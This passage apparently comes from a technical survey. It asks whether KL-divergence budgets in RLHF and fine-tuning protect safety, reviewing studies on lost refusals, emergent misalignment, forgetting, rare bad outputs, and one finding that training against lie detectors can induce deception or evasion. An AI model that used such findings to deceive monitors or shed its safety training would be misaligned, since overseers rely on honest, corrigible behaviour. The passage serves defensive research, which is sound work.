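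Other theoretical work covers f-divergences, which average a convex function of the probability ratio and include KL, chi-squared and total variation. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) derives the best policy for many of them, including a mixture of KL and chi-squared that Huang and colleagues proposed in 2025 to reduce overoptimization. With this mixture, a response's probability grows roughly in proportion to its reward once the ratio is large, instead of exponentially, while the KL part keeps every response possible. Wu and colleagues prove guarantees about how quickly an algorithm learns from preferences when rewards lie between 0 and 1, but these guarantees don't bound harmful behavior.

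### Bounded rewards and other safeguards

The simplest reply to the heavy-tail argument is to bound the reward, as tests that return 0 or 1 already do. Kwa and colleagues point out that bounding has a drawback when the true stakes are unbounded. For instance, a trading agent with clipped rewards is penalized no more for a huge loss than for a large one.

With a fixed coefficient β and rewards between 0 and 1, the tilted reference can't multiply any response's probability by more than exp(1/β). At β = 0.2 that factor is 148, so a behavior with a one-in-a-million probability under the reference stays below 0.015%. At β = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000 and the limit is about 2.2%. At β = 0.05 there is effectively no limit. An adaptive controller that lowers β to reach its KL target loosens this limit, so the lowest β it may use matters as much as the target. The limit applies to the best penalized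 policy, which real training may not reach, and it assumes that the algorithm doesn't rescale the rewards.

Developers can also combine a budget with monitoring. If a monitor catches 99% of harmful responses and its misses are unrelated to training, a harmful response rate of 1.7% falls to an undetected rate of 0.017%. In the worst case, though, the policy concentrates on the harmful responses that the monitor misses. If those make up one response in 100 million under the reference model, a budget of 0.15 nats still permits a rate of 1.2%. Testing the monitor on the trained policy's responses, as well as the reference model's, would reveal such a shift if the sample included the affected prompts.

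The value of a weak bound depends on the type of harm. A guarantee that a behavior occurs less than 2% of the time is useful for rudeness or careless errors, where the damage grows with frequency, but it offers little protection against an action that can cause serious harm if it happens once.

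## What evidence links divergence budgets to safety outcomes?

A divergence budget guarantees little in theory, so the case for using one as a safety measure depends on experiments. Some researchers fine-tune a model in many ways, measure the KL afterwards, and check whether the versions with higher KL behave worse. This correlation can mislead because a high learning rate may raise the KL and also do damage that the KL doesn't capture. Other researchers train with and without a KL penalty and keep everything else the same. This tests the penalty directly, but it shows the effect of a coefficient and doesn't establish how many nats of divergence are safe.

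### Loss of safety training

Developers often train a model to refuse harmful requests and later fine-tune it for another purpose. The later training can weaken the refusals even when its data are harmless. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, measured this effect in four Qwen 2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and one Mistral model. They first used GRPO to train each model on 1,000 harmful prompts, rewarding safety, and 1,000 harmless prompts, rewarding helpfulness. Then they fine-tuned the models on the GSM8K mathematics problems without a KL penalty. They varied the learning rate, the number of passes over the data, and whether they trained all the weights or only a small added set (LoRA).

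The safety reward fell as the KL from the safety-trained model grew, but less so for larger models. Helpfulness also fell, and nearly collapsed at about 0.3 nats per token. Sabbaghi and colleagues adopted that value as their budget because most of the training settings stayed below it. The budget marks where a model stops being useful, but staying below it does not ensure safety, because the safety reward was already falling at smaller divergences. The limit is also loose, since in the worst case it allows a one-in-a-million behavior to become certain after 46 tokens.

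Sabbaghi and colleagues did not force any model to stay within the budget. They used it as an estimate of how far later fine-tuning will go, and designed safety training to survive a move of that size. Their method, FRPO, maximizes the lowest average reward that any policy within ρ nats of the trained one could earn. The worst such policy is a tilted distribution, like the best policy under a KL penalty, but it favors low rewards: it multiplies each response's probability by exp(−r/λ), and a larger ρ means a smaller λ. Substituting it into the usual objective gives

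−λ · log E[exp(−r/λ)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref).

For large λ, the first term is about the average reward minus Var(r)/(2λ), so FRPO gives up some average reward for consistency. Suppose one policy scores 0.9 on every response, and another scores 1 on 90% of its responses and 0 on the rest. Both average 0.9, but at λ = 0.2 the first term is 0.9 for the consistent policy and 0.45 for the other. The inconsistent policy is more fragile because fine-tuning can make its bad responses more common with little divergence.

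FRPO and GRPO gave similar results at the end of safety training, but when Sabbaghi and colleagues then fine-tuned the Mistral versions in 48 different ways, the FRPO models kept more of their safety reward at a similar KL. Learning less from the new data does not explain this, because after fine-tuning on GSM8K the two versions scored within one percentage point of each other on tests of mathematics, general knowledge, instruction following and coding. One model can therefore lose much more safety than another at the same KL, depending on how the developer trained it beforehand.

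Sabbaghi and colleagues loosened the limit during safety training by lowering β. This let the FRPO policy move further from its own reference model and reach solutions that later fine-tuning damaged less.

The budget ρ also appears in their formula for choosing λ, σ/√(2ρ), where σ is the standard deviation of the reward. With σ = 0.07 and budgets from 0.02 to 0.3 nats, λ ranges from 0.35 down to 0.09, which includes the value of 0.2 that worked best in their sweep. But the derivation defines ρ for a whole response, and these budgets are per token. For a 100-token response, 0.3 nats per token is 30 nats, which gives λ = 0.009. The sweep is therefore better evidence for λ = 0.2 than the formula.

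### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned to write code with hidden security flaws also gave harmful answers to everyday questions unrelated to code. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when narrow training on bad examples makes a model broadly harmful. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a KL penalty prevents it.

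One study used supervised training to fine-tune Qwen 2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on subtly harmful answers in one of four fields, with 5,400 examples per field. The researchers added to the ordinary loss 0.1 times the KL divergence between the trained model and the original, computed on the training text. They then asked the models 24 open-ended questions from outside the field, and GPT-4o mini scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

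The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers from the smaller model. "Selected safety data" is an alternative defense that mixes in 5% ordinary, harmless examples, chosen because misaligned models assign them much lower probability than an aligned model does.

| Training data | Questions | No defense | KL penalty | Selected safety data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | General | 4.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
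| Code | Same field | 51.6 | 25.7 | 52.8 |
| Legal | General | 25.3 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| Legal | Same field | 22.7 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Medical | General | 19.8 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Medical | Same field | 51.7 | 35.8 | 52.4 |
| Security | General | 26.3 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Security | Same field | 16.8 | 6.6 | 18.2 |

The KL penalty cut general misalignment by 90% to 92% in every field. The model's general answers also became more coherent, so the improvement did not come from more answers failing the coherence test. Because the data and the rest of the training were the same, this is direct evidence that a KL penalty can reduce a safety failure. The penalty also changed how the model answered unrelated questions, even though it was computed only on legal or medical text.

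The KL penalty reduced misaligned answers within the fine-tuning domain by 31% to 62%. Kaczér and colleagues consider this a drawback, because they want a defense that still lets customers train relatively harmless narrow behaviors. General misalignment fell by much more, so slower learning alone probably doesn't explain the benefit.

The tests for lost accuracy on harmless tasks used algebra problems with the usual meanings of the operators, harder versions that swapped those meanings, and questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. Another test trained a 3-billion-parameter model on GSM8K by reinforcement learning. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

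| Task | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra, usual operators | 40.8 | 37.0 | 48.2 |
| Algebra, swapped operators (three levels) | 0 to 1 | 30 to 38 | 0 to 1 |
| Faroese questions | 0 | 41.6 | 44.6 |
| GSM8K, reinforcement learning | 66.3 | 90.7 | 87.7 |

With the penalty, the model learned nothing about the swapped operators. The original model assigns high probability to answers that use the usual meaning of a plus sign, so every correct answer under the new rules requires a large divergence. The Faroese result shows that the penalty does not prevent the model from learning all unfamiliar material, and Kaczér and colleagues leave open how much it would impede real tasks. The loss on GSM8K is small, and the test had only 100 problems.

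A coefficient of 0.1 looks too weak to stop learning completely. Suppose the original model gives the correct token a probability of one in a million. Minimizing the combined loss would still raise that probability to about 69% with a penalty of KL(π‖π_ref), or about 91% with KL(π_ref‖π). Either the training stopped well short of this optimum or the penalty was effectively stronger than its coefficient suggests. Either way, another team could not assume that 0.1 would have the same benefits and drawbacks in its own code.

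In another defense, Kaczér and colleagues had the original model answer a random sample of harmless prompts and mixed those answers into the training data. Training on these answers amounts to reducing KL(π_ref‖π) on those prompts, so it also keeps the model close to its reference, but on general prompts rather than on the task. The defense reduced general misalignment by 75% to 98%, depending on the field, and the model learned the narrow behavior as fully as it did with no defense. Much of the ordinary penalty's interference with learning may therefore come from applying it to the text the model is supposed to learn from.

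The protection from a KL penalty may not last once the penalty is removed. According to Kaczér and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues (2026) also suppressed emergent misalignment with a KL penalty, but found that misalignment generalized after minimal training without it. Soligo and colleagues argue that broad misalignment takes a smaller change in the weights than misalignment in one field only, and is more stable. If so, a penalty holds the model in a narrow solution that it tends to leave once the penalty is gone. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule in search of a narrow solution that would leave the model better aligned elsewhere. They found no strong example with a similar or lower training loss.

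Experiments on how easily models become misaligned and recover are sensitive to details of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, largely because response lengths differed between the datasets. After the researchers equalized the lengths, the model could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

The misalignment scores are also uncertain. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the scores shift substantially when researchers re-score identical answers with a different judge or threshold, and that they do not separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. When Kaczér and colleagues re-scored some of their answers with GPT-4o, the absolute scores changed but the ranking of the defenses stayed the same. Each figure in their comparison of misalignment comes from a single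 training run, so the tenfold reductions are more trustworthy than the small gaps between the best defenses.

### Forgetting earlier skills

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) reports that KL(π_ref‖π) on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96) in a small image classifier. Lambert cites this figure, but the paper reports a lower R² of 0.71 for language models.

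The classifier first learned to recognize handwritten digits and items of clothing. In the second stage, it only had to identify whether a digit was odd or even, and any answer with the right parity counted as correct. The researchers measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing. Divergence in the other direction, KL(π‖π_ref), predicted forgetting almost as well, with an R² of 0.93, while measures of how much the weights had changed reached an R² of at most 0.58.

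This task has many correct solutions, some closer to the original model than others. Suppose that for a picture of a 4, the original network gives 70% to "4", 1% to "0", 9% to the other even digits and 20% to odd digits. Removing the odd answers and rescaling the rest gives a policy that is always right and only 0.22 nats from the original. A network that learned always to answer "0" would also be right, but 4.6 nats away. Reinforcement learning tends toward the nearer solution, whereas supervised training moves toward whichever solution its labels specify. When Shenfeld and colleagues chose labels that minimized the divergence, supervised training forgot even less than reinforcement learning did. This is stronger evidence than the correlation, because they changed the distance while keeping the training method the same.

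In the language model experiments, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, science questions or tool use. They used no KL penalty in the reinforcement learning runs. They measured forgetting on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, coding and instruction following. The closest to a test of honesty was TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. None of the benchmarks tests whether a model still refuses harmful requests, so the finding about skills can't be assumed to hold for refusals, which a model might lose more easily than its knowledge of facts.

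In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) tested the KL penalty itself by training Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters using GRPO, once with β = 0.05 and once with β = 0. The penalty made little difference to the balance between learning and forgetting, except in Llama models trained on instruction following. The balance depended instead on whether the model learned from its own recent responses. Supervised training on responses the model generated at the start of each pass over the data also caused little or no forgetting.

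Chen and colleagues found a much weaker link between KL and forgetting, with a correlation of 0.52, equivalent to an R² of 0.27. These runs from their two smallest models show why:

| Model | Task | Trained on | KL(π_ref‖π) | Average loss on other tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5B | General knowledge | Original model's correct answers | 3.0 | 14.0 |
| Llama, 1B | General knowledge | Original model's correct answers | 39.3 | 34.6 |
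| Llama, 1B | General knowledge | A larger model's answers | 48.4 | 28.9 |
| Qwen, 1.5B | Arithmetic puzzles | GRPO | 34.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama, 1B | Arithmetic puzzles | GRPO | 70.6 | −0.6 |

The first model would have met a budget of 10 nats even though it lost 14 points, while the last would have exceeded it even though it lost nothing. This is probably partly because the divergences come from different tasks, and a model can change its behavior a great deal on arithmetic puzzles without changing it elsewhere.

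The two papers conflict less than their headline numbers suggest. In the runs of Shenfeld and colleagues, reinforcement learning stayed fairly close to the original model without any penalty, so a small penalty had little drift to prevent. A stronger penalty, or a task further from what the model already does, might give a different result. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting when the new task was far from the model's starting point.

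The forgetting score includes two safety datasets, WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest, but averages them with general knowledge, mathematics and other tasks. Stable scores on those other tasks could therefore hide a drop in refusals.

### Deception and rare bad outputs

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) found that weaker KL regularization was associated with more deception in one setting but made much less difference in another. Hollinsworth and colleagues got nearly the same honesty results whether they fixed the KL coefficient β or held KL at a target. The KL penalty's effect on honesty therefore seems to depend on the rest of the training setup.

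A model with a good average reward can still occasionally produce a terrible response. Reinforcement learning lowers the probability of a bad response mainly when the model generates it during training, so progress slows as such responses become rarer. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with RePULSe, which trains a second model to find low-reward responses that the main model might still give, and then directly lowers their probability in the main model.

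The RePULSe experiments used a model with 135 million parameters and another with 1 billion, and 20,000 prompts, some written to provoke bad responses. A response counted as bad if a reward model scored it below a threshold that the researchers set by reading examples. The researchers plotted the rate of bad responses against the average reward minus the KL penalty. RePULSe achieved a better tradeoff than ordinary reinforcement learning, especially at low rates of bad responses, even though its main model received half as many updates.

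Every method used the same KL coefficient, 0.2 for the smaller model and 2 for the larger, so the penalty can't account for the difference. Zhao and colleagues chose these fairly high values so that training would nearly finish on limited hardware. With weaker penalties, training took longer to converge, and RePULSe did much worse than ordinary methods that had twice as many updates.

KL divergence is a weak indicator of rare failures. If the reference model gives a bad response once in 1,000 times, removing that response adds only 0.001 nats of divergence. Almost any KL budget leaves room for this change, but a model can also stay within the budget without making it. A penalty with a fixed coefficient can even keep the bad response from disappearing entirely. If the response scores 10 points below everything else, the best policy at β = 2 still gives it about 7 times in a million, which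 amounts to thousands of bad responses for a company that handles billions of requests. At β = 0.2 the rate is effectively zero.

### From a coefficient to a budget

To justify a particular budget, researchers would need to train copies of one model at several KL targets, with the same data and number of updates, and then measure refusals, honesty and broad misalignment. An adaptive controller makes this experiment possible. In the studies above, the KL mostly resulted from other training choices. In the GSM8K runs of Sabbaghi and colleagues, for example, a higher learning rate could increase both the KL and the change in the weights, and the plot doesn't separate their effects on safety. Kaczér and colleagues isolated the penalty, but they used a coefficient of 0.1, which might produce a quite different KL in another model.

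An outsider can't tell from a published setting, such as DeepSeek's β for R1-Zero, how far training moved the model or what happened to its refusals. A laboratory that wanted to present a divergence budget as a safety measure would have to name the reference model, the prompts, the direction of the KL and whether the limit applies per token or per response. It would also have to publish the safety test it used to choose the limit.

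### Why closeness preserves faults too

A KL penalty pulls a model toward the reference whether the reference behaves well or badly. Under the tilted-reference formula, if a safety-trained reference refuses 99% of harmful requests, the fine-tuned model will too, as long as the reward doesn't depend on refusals.

Suppose the reference model refuses only 40% of harmful requests, and the developer tries to fix this with a reward of 1 for refusing and 0 for complying. With a KL penalty of β = 0.5, the best policy refuses 83% of the time. At β = 0.1, it refuses more than 99.9% of the time. A strong penalty that would protect a safe model therefore makes an unsafe one harder to fix. Sabbaghi and colleagues chose Mistral partly because it lacks built-in safeguards, and staying close to such a model does not prevent harmful outputs.

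For this reason, Cundy and Gleave recommend strong regularization only toward a reference model that is trusted and honest. Kaczér and colleagues also assume that their original model is aligned. Even a reference that behaves well may have hidden weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues used the original model's internal activity, before any harmful training, to predict how well aligned a fine-tuned model's answers to particular questions would be. This suggests that fine-tuning partly brings out tendencies the original model already had.

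The formula also overestimates how much good behavior is preserved, because it treats every prompt separately. In a real model, all prompts share the same weights, and a penalty computed on mathematics problems doesn't directly protect refusals on prompts that never appear in training. A developer who wants to keep refusals should therefore include harmful prompts among those used to measure or penalize KL, and also test the refusals directly.
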